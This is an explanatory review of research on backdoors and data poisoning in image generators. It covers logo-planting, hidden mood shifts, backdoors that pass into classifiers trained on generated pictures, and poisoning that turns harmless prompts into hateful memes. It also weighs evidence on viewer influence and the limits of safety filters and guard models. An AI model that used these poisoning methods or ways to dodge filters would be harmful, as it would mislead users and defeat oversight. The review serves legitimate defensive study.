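$$r_w = \frac{\text{poisoned pictures with } w \text{ in the caption}}{\text{all pictures with } w \text{ in the caption}}$$

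Few pictures in a varied dataset show backpacks, so an attacker who puts the logo on those can bring $r_w$ close to 1 while keeping $r$ at 0.05. The number of poisoned pictures still matters. At 1 percent, only 30 pictures in a set of 3,000 were poisoned, which was probably too few to override SDXL's earlier training on backpacks.

The quality phrase is the more worrying trigger because many users add such words to every prompt out of habit. The logo would appear in nearly as wide a range of pictures as in an attack with no trigger, but the attack would need only a fraction of the poisoning.

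The severity of the limitation depends on who assembles the dataset. A quarter of a collection the size of LAION-400M is 100 million pictures, more than any advertiser could realistically alter and plant. But someone who uploads a ready-made dataset controls all of it, and the dataset for the tarot style had only 78 pictures.

The victim also has to train for long enough, and a user who stops early might never see a logo. With a quarter of the Midjourney set poisoned, the first logo appeared after an average of 28 passes through the data, in a test that generated just four pictures per pass.

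### Screening the training pictures

A careful user might look through a downloaded dataset before training on it. To test whether this would reveal the poisoning, Jang and colleagues showed reviewers 25 poisoned pictures mixed with 25 originals, one at a time, and asked which were fit for training. They warned the reviewers that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures, but the reviewers flagged only about 0.5 to 1.5 percent as manipulated, at about the same rate for poisoned pictures and originals. The reviewers easily caught logos that the researchers had simply pasted on at random.

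All 25 poisoned pictures contained the same logo, so the reviewers saw it in half of the pictures in a single sitting, and still didn't notice the repetition. They were looking for signs of editing, and a small emblem on a bag or a mug is ordinary in a photograph. The result may not hold for every picture, because the researchers had left out those in which the logo looked wrong. It was especially difficult to make the logo look right in smooth scenes such as snowfields.

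When shown the same kind of pictures one at a time, GPT-4o flagged about 6 percent of the poisoned ones, close to its false-alarm rate on originals. A CLIP filter would do no better, because adding the logo changed a picture's match with its caption by about 0.008, and an attacker can start from pictures that match their captions well.

GPT-4o did better when the researchers showed it several pictures together and asked about the whole set. It could then pick out the repeated logo, and after finding it once, it kept finding it in later pictures. When they joined four pictures into one image, GPT-4o often noticed the logo but still missed some of the poisoned pictures. *Silent Branding Attack* gives examples but no detection rate, so it shows that the approach can work but not how reliably. The researchers found the approach too expensive to run over a whole dataset. GPT-4o dates from 2024,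 and newer models may well be cheaper and better at this.

*TraceGuard* (2026), a later paper by Li, Xiao and colleagues, describes a filter that needs less computation and also compares examples across a whole dataset. It measures how well each picture and its text fit in with similar examples, and how often short pieces of text recur, then removes the examples that stand out on several of these measures. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The tests covered models that match pictures with text or answer questions about them, not models that generate pictures.

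Silent Branding would be hard for this filter to detect. The attack keeps the original captions, so they contain no suspicious phrase. The altered images had a CLIP similarity of about 0.97 to their originals, so most would keep nearly the same neighbours.

The lack of a trigger does help someone who inspects the finished model instead of the data. The inspector doesn't have to guess any secret words, because a batch of pictures from any prompts should include some with the logo. At a rate of 10.5 percent, about ten of 100 pictures would have it. The inspector still has to notice the logo, which is easier if it is unfamiliar than if it is a famous one that a clean model also draws sometimes.

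### A mood with no fixed visual sign

Huang and colleagues planted a mood, which varies more from picture to picture than a logo does. In their scenario, a company that runs an image service gives one group of users slightly gloomier pictures than another for the same prompts. A girl might lose her smile in one picture, while in another the sky turns grey or a figure's shoulders drop.

They changed neither the prompt nor the image-generating network. Between the text encoder and the denoiser, they inserted a small module that alters the prompt's embedding. The difference between the embeddings of a neutral sentence and a sadder version of it is a direction in the embedding space. Averaged over many such pairs of sentences, these differences gave a general direction for sadness. For a prompt with embedding $v$, the module passes on

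$$\tilde{v} = v + d(v)$$

where $d(v)$ is the general direction, adjusted to suit the prompt. Without the adjustment, some pictures changed too much and others too little. The module acts on every prompt, so the user doesn't have to type anything in particular.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect with LLaVA, the image-reading model that Naseh's group also used. They asked it whether each altered picture was more negative or more positive than the clean one, or about the same. For comparison, they also asked it about pairs of clean pictures.

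| Generator | Change | More negative | More positive | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | none | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | negative mood | 80.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | positive mood | 14.6% | 83.7% | 1.7% |
| FLUX | none | 8.0% | 21.2% | 70.8% |
| FLUX | negative mood | 65.4% | 34.4% | 0.2% |

The FLUX result is weaker than the rise from 8 to 65 percent suggests. With the module added, LLaVA almost never answered "same", and it rated a third of the pictures that were meant to be gloomier as more positive. Some of the rise therefore reflects pictures that changed without becoming gloomier. The shift was much cleaner on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where LLaVA rated 95.1 percent of animal pictures and 89.2 percent of landscapes as more negative, even though the module was developed on scenes with people.

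The pictures still matched their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP score was 0.3633 for the clean model and 0.3637 with the negative mood. Openly rewriting the prompt with gloomy adjectives had a slightly stronger effect on mood, at 89.1 percent, but it lowered the score to 0.3458 and changed much more of the picture.

An experiment with 24 people suggests that viewers notice the mood without suspecting tampering. When asked which of two pictures was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3 percent of the time and the original 8.9 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. They chose the two about equally often when asked which was more likely to contain a planted bias (35.8 percent for the altered picture and 35.7 percent for the original). The exact percentages are uncertain with so few participants, but the difference between the two results is large. The participants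 also saw both versions together, whereas a normal user sees only one.

This payload takes a different form in each picture, so a defender can't search for it as one would search for a logo or a red tie. Two existing methods for reducing bias in embeddings didn't help. They left the negative rate at 78.2 and 79.6 percent, and one of them damaged the match with the prompt so badly that the CLIP score fell to 0.139. The attack's weak point is its module, an extra component that the original model doesn't have. Someone who downloads the model could find the module by comparing the model's parts with the publisher's version, but a customer of an online service can't make that comparison.

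Logos can also enter pictures through weaknesses outside the model. Some online services save computing time by starting a new picture from stored work on a similar earlier prompt. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an outsider could use this shared store to put logos into other customers' pictures, with FLUX as the main test model. Testing a separate copy of the model would not reveal this attack, because the logos come from the store.

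### When generated pictures become training data

People post the pictures they generate, and developers collect pictures from the web to train new models. Jang and colleagues tested whether a logo could spread this way by fine-tuning fresh models on unfiltered pictures from poisoned ones. In one trial, the logo appeared in 51 percent of the poisoned model's pictures and 43 percent of the fresh model's. The rates in the other three trials were 48 and 41 percent, 43 and 35 percent, and 18 and 7 percent.

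The three higher rates exceeded what the main experiment would predict. In that experiment, a half-poisoned dataset gave a rate of 25.6 percent, and training on pictures of which 51 percent contain a logo should give a similar rate. The researchers attribute the difference to the different logos used in these trials, which would mean that some logos spread far more easily than others. The trials also used only pictures from a poisoned model. A developer who mixed in pictures from elsewhere would reduce the poisoned share, and the fourth trial suggests that a weak payload fades quickly.

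A payload can also appear more often in generated pictures than in the training data. Pan et al. (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, found this in generators trained on data where some of the pictures were stamped with a visual pattern. They used the effect for defense, since existing detectors find a more frequent pattern more easily.

The next model in the chain may be a classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. Developers who have few labelled photographs sometimes generate more pictures to train it. A tampered generator could add a faint pattern to its pictures of aeroplanes, for example, and a classifier trained on them would learn to associate the pattern with aeroplanes. The attacker could then make the classifier label any picture an aeroplane by adding the pattern to it. The same pattern is the payload of the generator's backdoor and the trigger of the classifier's.

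Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, showed that a backdoor can pass from an image generator to classifiers trained on its pictures, even when every picture has the right content and the right label. When the generator was trained from scratch on small images, the attacker's pattern fooled the classifiers between about 60 and nearly 100 percent of the time. With Stable Diffusion fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the rate was only 2.5 percent, because the model's compression and denoising tend to blur out fine patterns. Lu and colleagues got a much higher rate by changing how they fine-tuned the model, so this blurring offers little protection against a determined attacker.

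*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, in which the triggered pictures do not match their prompts. For example, certain ordinary words or common misspellings in a request for a cat make the tampered Stable Diffusion model draw a dog with a special pattern. A developer who generates pictures in bulk would then label the dog "cat". A person would see the mistake, but the pattern misleads automatic checks. The researchers used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check 180 such pictures against their labels, and 97.2 percent passed.

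Al Nahian and colleagues then trained classifiers on the generated pictures and a small number of real ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the attack succeeded 97 to nearly 100 percent of the time across seven classifier designs. The classifiers were also 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs than classifiers trained on the real pictures alone, so the generator would seem useful to the developer.

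The attack needed very few triggered pictures. The success rate was 50 percent when the trigger appeared in 0.5 percent of the prompts, or about 50 of 10,000, and 94 percent when it appeared in 2 percent. This is probably because, as with "backpack", no clean pictures contain the pattern, so nothing in the training data contradicts the pattern's link to the label.

Most backdoors in image generators wouldn't spread like this. According to a summary on the website PaperNotes, when Al Nahian's group trained classifiers on pictures from models with the BadT2I and Rickrolling backdoors, the attacks succeeded at most 13 percent of the time. The newer attack was somewhat weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, where it succeeded 91.3 percent of the time for the one pair of categories tested and sometimes left visible grain in the pictures. Most of these tests used small pictures and simple categories, though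 *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports high success rates for a related attack on traffic-sign classifiers.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried a defence available to the user of an infected classifier, cleaning each incoming picture with a separate diffusion model. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 18.7 percent, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 85.6 to 52.6 percent.

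## Whether such images change what viewers think

Some of the researchers who built these backdoors tested whether people notice the tampering, but not whether the pictures change anyone's opinions. Naseh and colleagues chose their bald president as a stand-in for propaganda, and Jang and colleagues write in *Silent Branding Attack* that users who keep seeing a logo come to prefer the brand, but neither group measured these effects. A sceptic could argue that details viewers don't notice won't influence them. The evidence on influence comes from experiments with untampered image generators, web searches, advertising and chatbots. Whether a picture changes what viewers think seems to depend on what it is meant to change.

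### A simulated image generator

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the situation of someone using a backdoored model. Across three studies, 1,881 people in the United States thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, which included 12 occupations such as physicist and nurse, and judged how many of the four pictures for each prompt looked like real photographs. Sim and colleagues had made all the pictures beforehand with SDXL and controlled how many pictures in each set of four showed women. A baseline group saw only objects such as books and DVDs.

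Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who sorts faster when words for men share a key with words for brilliance gets a positive score, and a score of zero means no such association. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{baseline group's mean} - \text{other group's mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

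A positive $d$ therefore means less bias than in the baseline group.

| Study | Pictures for each occupation | Mean score | Baseline mean | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four match the stereotype | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | three of four match it | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | two women, two men | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 1 | all four contradict it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | all four contradict it | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
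| 3 | two women, two men | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 3 | all four contradict it | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Only the 0.29 is statistically significant. In Study 2, people who saw pictures contradicting the stereotype also scored lower than a group who saw no pictures (d = 0.21), but the difference was barely significant. In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues are unsure why, and suggest that people may have been tired of the subject in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration. Chance is a simpler explanation. The three comparisons with the baseline average about 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero.

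Pictures that matched the stereotype did not increase the bias. The uncertainty range for the all-stereotype group extends to an increase of 0.16, which rules out a large increase but not a small one. Sim and colleagues think people already held the stereotype and that a few dozen pictures were too few to strengthen it. Participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance didn't change in any group where the researchers measured them.

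These conditions are fairly close to what a backdoor produces. The female-professor backdoor's 68.5 percent share of women falls between the even split, which had no effect, and the full reversal, which had an effect in some studies. One session with that model would probably do little to change a user's implicit bias.

Long-term use might have a larger effect. In the first two studies, more frequent users of image generators expressed more gender bias and sexism. But the correlations were weak (between 0.13 and 0.21 in Study 2), and they don't show that the images caused the bias. For example, men scored higher than women on most of these measures, so the pattern could appear because men use the generators more.

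### What viewers take to be typical

Other researchers found clearer effects when they asked people how common something is. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) ran four experiments in which participants saw six generated pictures and then gave an estimate, such as the percentage of US accountants who are men. On three of the four topics, people who saw one-sided pictures, such as six men, gave more biased estimates than people who saw none. The exception was the share of White people in certain jobs. More varied pictures reduced the bias on all four topics.

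AlDahoul and colleagues found no significant difference between presenting the pictures as AI-generated and presenting them as an artist's work. Labeling a picture as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect viewers from a bias in it. The experiments are less informative about subtle biases, because participants had to describe each person's features just before giving their estimate, and a series of six men is easy to notice.

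An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used much briefer exposure. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made the choices again. White men appeared in 85 percent of the generated pictures. Participants chose a White man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the rate fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 13. A follow-up experiment gave a similar result.

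The same researchers also tested whether people know when an algorithm has influenced them. 120 participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimates. A biased algorithm made their later judgements worse by as much as an accurate one made them better, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People can therefore underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, although these participants were openly shown the algorithm's answers, whereas a backdoor is hidden.

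In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues asked 423 people to search Google for pictures of 22 occupations, for written descriptions of them, or, as a control, for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were 0.06 more strongly gendered than those of either other group. The pictures they found were 0.42 more gendered than the written descriptions, so the difference in beliefs was about a seventh of the difference in what people saw. The picture group also showed more implicit bias than the control group, even three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues regard the implicit results as only suggestive.

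Together, these studies suggest that pictures change people's sense of what is typical more easily than they change a stereotype people already hold. A backdoor that affects who appears as a doctor or a professor is therefore more worrying than the null results of Sim and colleagues alone would imply. The evidence is much less relevant to the backdoor that produces a bald president in a red tie, because it is unclear what belief a viewer would form from that image.

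### Repeated logos

For logos, Jang and colleagues rely on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. If this effect works even when people don't notice what they have seen, a hidden logo can still be harmful.

Some evidence suggests that such images do change what viewers think. Ferraro, Bettman and Chartrand showed viewers photographs of ordinary people near bottles of Dasani water, according to the news report *Subconscious encounters* (2008). Viewers became more likely to choose Dasani over three other brands, even if they were unaware of having seen the logo. These photographs are similar to the images the Silent Branding attack produces. In *At the Roots of Product Placement*, students who saw brands in film clips liked the products more than students who didn't, whether or not they recognised the brands afterwards.

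New brands may benefit most. *I like you, but don't remember you* (Gledhill, Smith and Medway, 2020) tested invented brands on 300 people and found that frequent placement in a videogame can improve attitudes to a brand. *Silent persuasion. Incidental use of promotional merchandise benefits unfamiliar brands* reports two laboratory experiments in which people who used an object with a logo, without noticing the logo, reacted more positively to an unfamiliar brand but not to a familiar one. Seeing posters had less effect than handling the object. This evidence suggests that a backdoor that adds McDonald's branding to burgers might do little for McDonald's, while an unknown company could gain more. The Dasani result complicates this, since Dasani was already on sale.

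The number of exposures matters too. At the 10.5 percent rate found when a quarter of the Midjourney set was poisoned, someone who generated 200 pictures would see the logo about 21 times. Someone who came across one of those pictures online would probably not see the logo. The attack would therefore affect the model's users most, unless they share many pictures.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

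Political opinions appear harder to change covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did the same, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

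The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because participants have to sit through the argument, whereas ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to change their minds.

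The image experiments have a similar weakness. Participants were paid to look at the pictures, and most answered questions about them within minutes. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects seen in studies of chatbots have not appeared in the real world. The US midterm elections are sometimes given as an example. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and the Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted (CNA, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, 2026). But nobody knows what the result would have been without the advertisements, and many were too absurd to test subtle persuasion.

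Pictures may change opinions less than the covert chatbot did. A chatbot can give reasons and adapt them to the person, but a gloomy sky or a red tie contains no argument about economic policy. If the open conversation worked because people engaged with its arguments, pictures can't work the same way.

But the chatbot also had a harder task, because it argued against opinions people already held. Many people have no opinion about an unknown logo and only a vague idea of how many accountants are men. A picture also makes no claim for a viewer to dispute. Guilbeault and colleagues found that people who uploaded gendered pictures of an occupation gave more strongly gendered ratings than people who uploaded gendered text about it (0.41 compared with 0.35). And the chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, whereas a backdoor with no trigger can affect a picture of anything. The 1-point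 result is therefore good evidence against fears of covert political conversion, but weaker evidence about opinions of brands or beliefs about who does which job.

### Small effects on many people

A small average effect can still matter if enough people are exposed. If $N$ people use a model, a share $q$ of them see the payload, and seeing it changes the answer of a share $\delta$, then

$$\text{people changed} = N \times q \times \delta$$

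If a million users all saw the payload and it had a 1-point effect, 10,000 of them would change their answer, which could decide a close vote. The word-pair backdoors would change far fewer answers, because each trigger would appear in fewer than one prompt in 20,000. A user who writes 100 prompts has at most about a 0.5 percent chance of activating one. Even if a single picture had the full 1-point effect, only about 50 of the million users would change their answer.

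The weak point of this argument is $\delta$, which could be zero. If Velez and colleagues divided their participants evenly, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, more than twice the covert effect they measured. The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect that small, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, is

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.034^2} \approx 13{,}600$$

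Researchers can use fewer participants if they also measure people's views beforehand. Still, Sim and colleagues had about 170 people per group, so where they found no effect, they could easily have missed one that would matter across a large population.

None of these experiments used a backdoored image model. A direct test would give some people a clean model and others a backdoored one for several weeks of normal use, then ask both groups about the brand or profession the backdoor targets. Until someone runs such a test, we can only guess how large the effect on the public is, and the best guess for political opinions is that it is small.

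Some harms don't depend on changing what viewers think. Jang and colleagues point out that their method could insert hate symbols instead of logos. A business that published such a picture without noticing the symbol could lose customers as soon as somebody else recognised it. A hidden backdoor also takes away users' choice about what a generator shows them. When Sim and colleagues asked how a generator should depict men and women at work, 44 percent of participants preferred the real proportions, 32 percent preferred equal numbers, and only 4 percent wanted pictures that go against the stereotype.

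## What safety filters check in a single image

Image services run automatic filters meant to stop hate symbols of the kind Jang and colleagues warned about, but not ordinary details such as red ties. Developers can filter the training pairs, the prompt and the finished picture, and the checks on finished pictures have improved since 2022. But those checks judge one image at a time, with or without its prompt, so they can't detect a prompt-aligned backdoor, which changes only how often something appears across many images.

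### Filtering the training pairs

The CLIP filter compares an image's embedding with its caption's and discards pairs that match poorly. Most of the images Naseh and colleagues generated for their attack passed this filter because the captions described them accurately.

Developers also screen training pictures for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company uses safety classifiers to reduce the amount of explicit and other harmful material in its training data. Such a classifier can catch a pornographic picture even if its caption is accurate, but it isn't designed to flag harmless details such as a red tie.

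### Filtering the prompt

A prompt filter blocks requests for banned content before the model generates an image. One common method measures how similar the prompt's CLIP embedding is to those of harmful concepts, one concept at a time. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes a steadier version, in which a small added network adjusts the prompt's embedding and the filter compares it with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts. OpenAI instead uses a language model to check each request against the company's written policies.

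*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls such checks external safeguards, as opposed to internal ones that alter the model. It found that existing defences work fairly well on prompts that name the harmful thing and less well on prompts that avoid the word. A backdoor is harder still to catch, because the user doesn't want the payload and the prompt doesn't hint at it. The link between the words and the payload is in the model's weights, which a prompt filter doesn't examine. The filter could stop the president backdoor only by refusing all requests for presidents who are writing, and a defender would need to know the trigger already to do that.

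### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Early Stable Diffusion models came with an image classifier that checked each finished picture. Its code was public but undocumented, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did.

The checker doesn't use the prompt. It runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder to get a vector $v$ and compares this with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$. Each stored vector is the text embedding of a banned concept and has its own threshold $t_i$. The program replaces the picture with a black image if

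$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to any of them, the program lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the picture.

The developers published the vectors without the words they represent. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts refer to children. None covers violence or gore, and the researchers found that the checker let violent pictures through. The developers told them they had left out the words to spare users explicit language. Without the words, people who built services on the model couldn't tell what the filter covered.

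An image of a bald president in a red tie is far from all of these concepts. Adding an eighteenth vector for red ties might not help much, because $v$ summarises the whole picture and barely changes with small details, such as the logos that Jang and colleagues edited into training pictures.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen attempts is a small sample, but the researchers also found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the banned concepts. A filter built on CLIP's associations can therefore introduce a bias, in this case against pictures of one politician.

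### Guard models

Many newer filters are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. Some accept images as well as text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, released in June 2026, takes in a prompt and, optionally, one image, a chatbot's response and a policy written by the operator. It compares them with a list of harm categories, or with the operator's policy, and labels the input and the response separately. The operator then decides what to block. *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* lists the previous version's categories, which include violence, sexual content, illegal weapons, self-harm, identity hate, harassment, fraud and political misinformation.

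NVIDIA reports that the model correctly labelled 89 percent of the prompts in one test collection, VLGuard, and 55 percent in another, MM-SafetyBench. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists MM-SafetyBench as containing only unsafe requests, so the model missed 45 percent of them. To estimate false alarms, NVIDIA ran the model on three collections that it assumed were entirely safe. The model flagged 3 percent, 6 percent and 0.1 percent of the items in them.

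A backdoored image comes with a harmless prompt, so a safety filter has to find the problem in the image. Wang and colleagues tested several filters on images with prompts and on images alone. The results below are F1 scores out of 100 for unsafe content. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a filter caught with the share of flagged items that were actually unsafe.

| Guard model | Pictures with prompts (VLGuard) | Pictures alone (LLaVAGuard test set) | Pictures alone (SafeAtlas-Bench) |
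|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88.2 | 43.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.9 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8B | 94.1 | 71.7 | 73.5 |

Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, uses a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). SafeAtlas Guard is Wang and colleagues' own model, and its score in the last column is inflated because they labelled that test set the same way as its training data. The other two guards did far worse without a prompt. The collections use different definitions of unsafe, which may explain part of the drop, but the guards probably also rely heavily on the text. That reliance would be a weakness against any backdoor, including one whose payload is on the list of harms.

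Large services combine several of these filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request. A second model, which can read both text and pictures, then checks all of the generator's inputs and the picture it produces. OpenAI tested this system on prompts written to produce banned images. With the larger of the two image models, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the share that led to such an unsafe picture was 0.52 percent. OpenAI notes that these prompts were deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use. It did not publish a false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts alongside these figures.

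These results suggest that the filters work well against requests for the harms OpenAI tracks, which also include hate, extremism, self-harm and political content. They don't show whether the filters catch planted details that break no rule. A picture of an unnamed bald president at a desk fits its prompt and should violate none of these policies, so even a filter that made no mistakes would let it through.

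### What happens if a filter blocks the payload

Suppose a defender learns what the payload is and adds a rule that blocks every picture with attribute $a$ generated from a prompt $y$. The rule blocks a share $\hat{p}(a \mid y)$ of the tampered model's pictures and a share $p(a \mid y)$ of the clean model's, so its false-alarm rate equals the attribute's base rate in the clean model. In the president example, blocking every bald president in a red tie stops 64.6 percent of the tampered model's pictures and 12.0 percent of the clean model's.

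The rule keeps the payload from users of the tampered model. But a clean model would draw a bald president in a red tie 12 percent of the time, and its users lose those pictures for no reason. Because neither group can now see this figure, the filter has replaced a bias towards it with a bias against it.

A cleverer rule can't avoid this trade-off as long as it depends only on the picture and the prompt. Let $b_1$ be the share of pictures with the attribute that the rule blocks, and $b_0$ the share of pictures without it. Assume that the two models' pictures with the attribute are otherwise alike, and that the same is true of their pictures without it. The shares blocked are then

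$$\text{tampered: } \hat{p}\,b_1 + (1-\hat{p})\,b_0 \qquad \text{clean: } p\,b_1 + (1-p)\,b_0$$

and the difference between them is

$$(\hat{p} - p)(b_1 - b_0) \leq \hat{p} - p$$

For the president, the share of pictures blocked can be at most 52.6 percentage points higher for the tampered model than for the clean one. Only a rule that blocks every picture with the attribute and no others reaches this limit. A rule that blocks only half the pictures with the attribute stops 32.3 percent of the tampered model's pictures and 6.0 percent of the clean model's, which halves both the detections and the false alarms of the stricter rule.

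The assumption may not hold exactly. For example, Naseh and colleagues made their poisoned pictures with Midjourney, so the tampered model may have picked up some of Midjourney's style along with the red tie. A detector that recognised such traces could exceed the limit, but a defender would probably need example pictures from a model already known to be tampered with to build one.

### How much one picture proves

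A single picture is also weak evidence about the model that drew it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is tampered with, after it draws one picture with the attribute, are

$$\frac{P(\text{tampered} \mid a, y)}{P(\text{clean} \mid a, y)} = \frac{P(\text{tampered})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{\hat{p}(a \mid y)}{p(a \mid y)}$$

For the president, the last factor is 64.6 / 12.0, or about 5.4. If one model in 1,000 has this backdoor, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 5.4:999, a probability of about 0.5 percent.

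The probability stays so low because a picture with the attribute almost certainly came from a clean model. If one of 1,000 models has been tampered with and each draws 100 pictures of a president writing, the tampered model produces about 65 bald presidents in red ties, while the 999 clean ones produce about 11,988 in total. A picture without the attribute lowers the odds of tampering to about 0.4 times their previous value.

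The factor for the six attributes that Naseh and colleagues planted ranges from 1.6, for the old Chinese person, to 8.0, for the female professor. Even a factor of 8 raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 8 in 1,000. However, evidence from several images adds up, and tests that compare many images use this.

A clean model should almost never draw one of the invented logos from the Silent Branding experiments, so a single image that clearly shows one would be strong evidence of tampering. A filter could also block that logo while rejecting almost no legitimate images. But the defender has to know which logo to look for, and an attacker can avoid this kind of detection by choosing something that clean models also draw.

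Even a rule with a low false-alarm rate would block many harmless images at a large service. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). A rule that wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of them would block 4 million a week.

### When the payload is itself banned

Filters are much more useful when the payload belongs to a banned category. A clean model asked for a cat almost never draws pornography, so $p(a \mid y)$ is close to zero and a filter can block the payload with few false alarms. Defenders also don't need to know the trigger, because an image classifier can detect the banned content regardless of the prompt.

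In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that a harmless request, such as one for a photo of a cat, produced a hateful meme. They tested four memes, including an antisemitic caricature and Pepe the Frog. Twenty doctored training pictures were enough in every case they tested, and five were enough in some. The model's original developers had screened its training data for explicit content, but that could not prevent later tampering.

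The tampering was easy to notice because it also changed pictures of other subjects. A model that drew the antisemitic meme for "cat" also drew it for "dog", and its pictures of trucks and aeroplanes resembled the meme. Wu and colleagues had the clean model draw each subject and measured how similar the pictures were. The tampering had a stronger effect on subjects whose pictures were more similar to those of the target. Even pictures of trucks were about 60 percent similar to pictures of cats, which helps explain why the damage spread so far.

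The damage also showed up in FID, the standard quality measure, for which lower is better. The clean model scored 40.4, and the model with the antisemitic meme scored 91.9. Wu and colleagues expect the owner of an image service to notice such side effects and decide not to use the model. But the word-pair backdoors hardly changed the scores on ordinary prompts, so the same routine test would miss them.

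However, an attacker can reduce the side effects. After the researchers changed the training set to limit the spread, the FID for the antisemitic meme fell to 49.4, and the FIDs for the other three memes were within about 2 points of the clean model's. The memes still appeared for the target prompt, though slightly less faithfully. A quality check therefore catches careless tampering of this kind but may miss a more careful version.

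An image filter would still have a chance to catch the payload. In one test, Wu and colleagues made the model draw naked figures when asked for a cat. The Stable Diffusion checker targets this kind of content, so it should stop many of these pictures. The memes are harder to catch. Wu and colleagues report that the checker classifies Pepe the Frog as safe. They also cite another classifier, MHSC, which was over 90 percent accurate at detecting unsafe images across five categories, including hateful content, but only 44 percent accurate on hateful memes. A classifier has to have learned how people use a particular cartoon frog to recognize it as hateful, because its shape alone doesn't show this.

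Current filters may do better. In OpenAI's tests, only 0.36 percent of the prompts written to produce hateful images led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. But those prompts contained cues that the filters could detect, unlike an ordinary request for a picture of a cat.

Wu and colleagues recommend that services compare each generated picture with known hateful memes, train classifiers on those memes, and keep adding new ones as they appear. They also suggest collecting user reports and retraining the model on correct pictures for the affected prompts. Retraining on unrelated pictures was not enough: after they fine-tuned a tampered model on ten pictures of a cartoon car, its pictures for the target prompt were still over 75 percent similar to the antisemitic meme.

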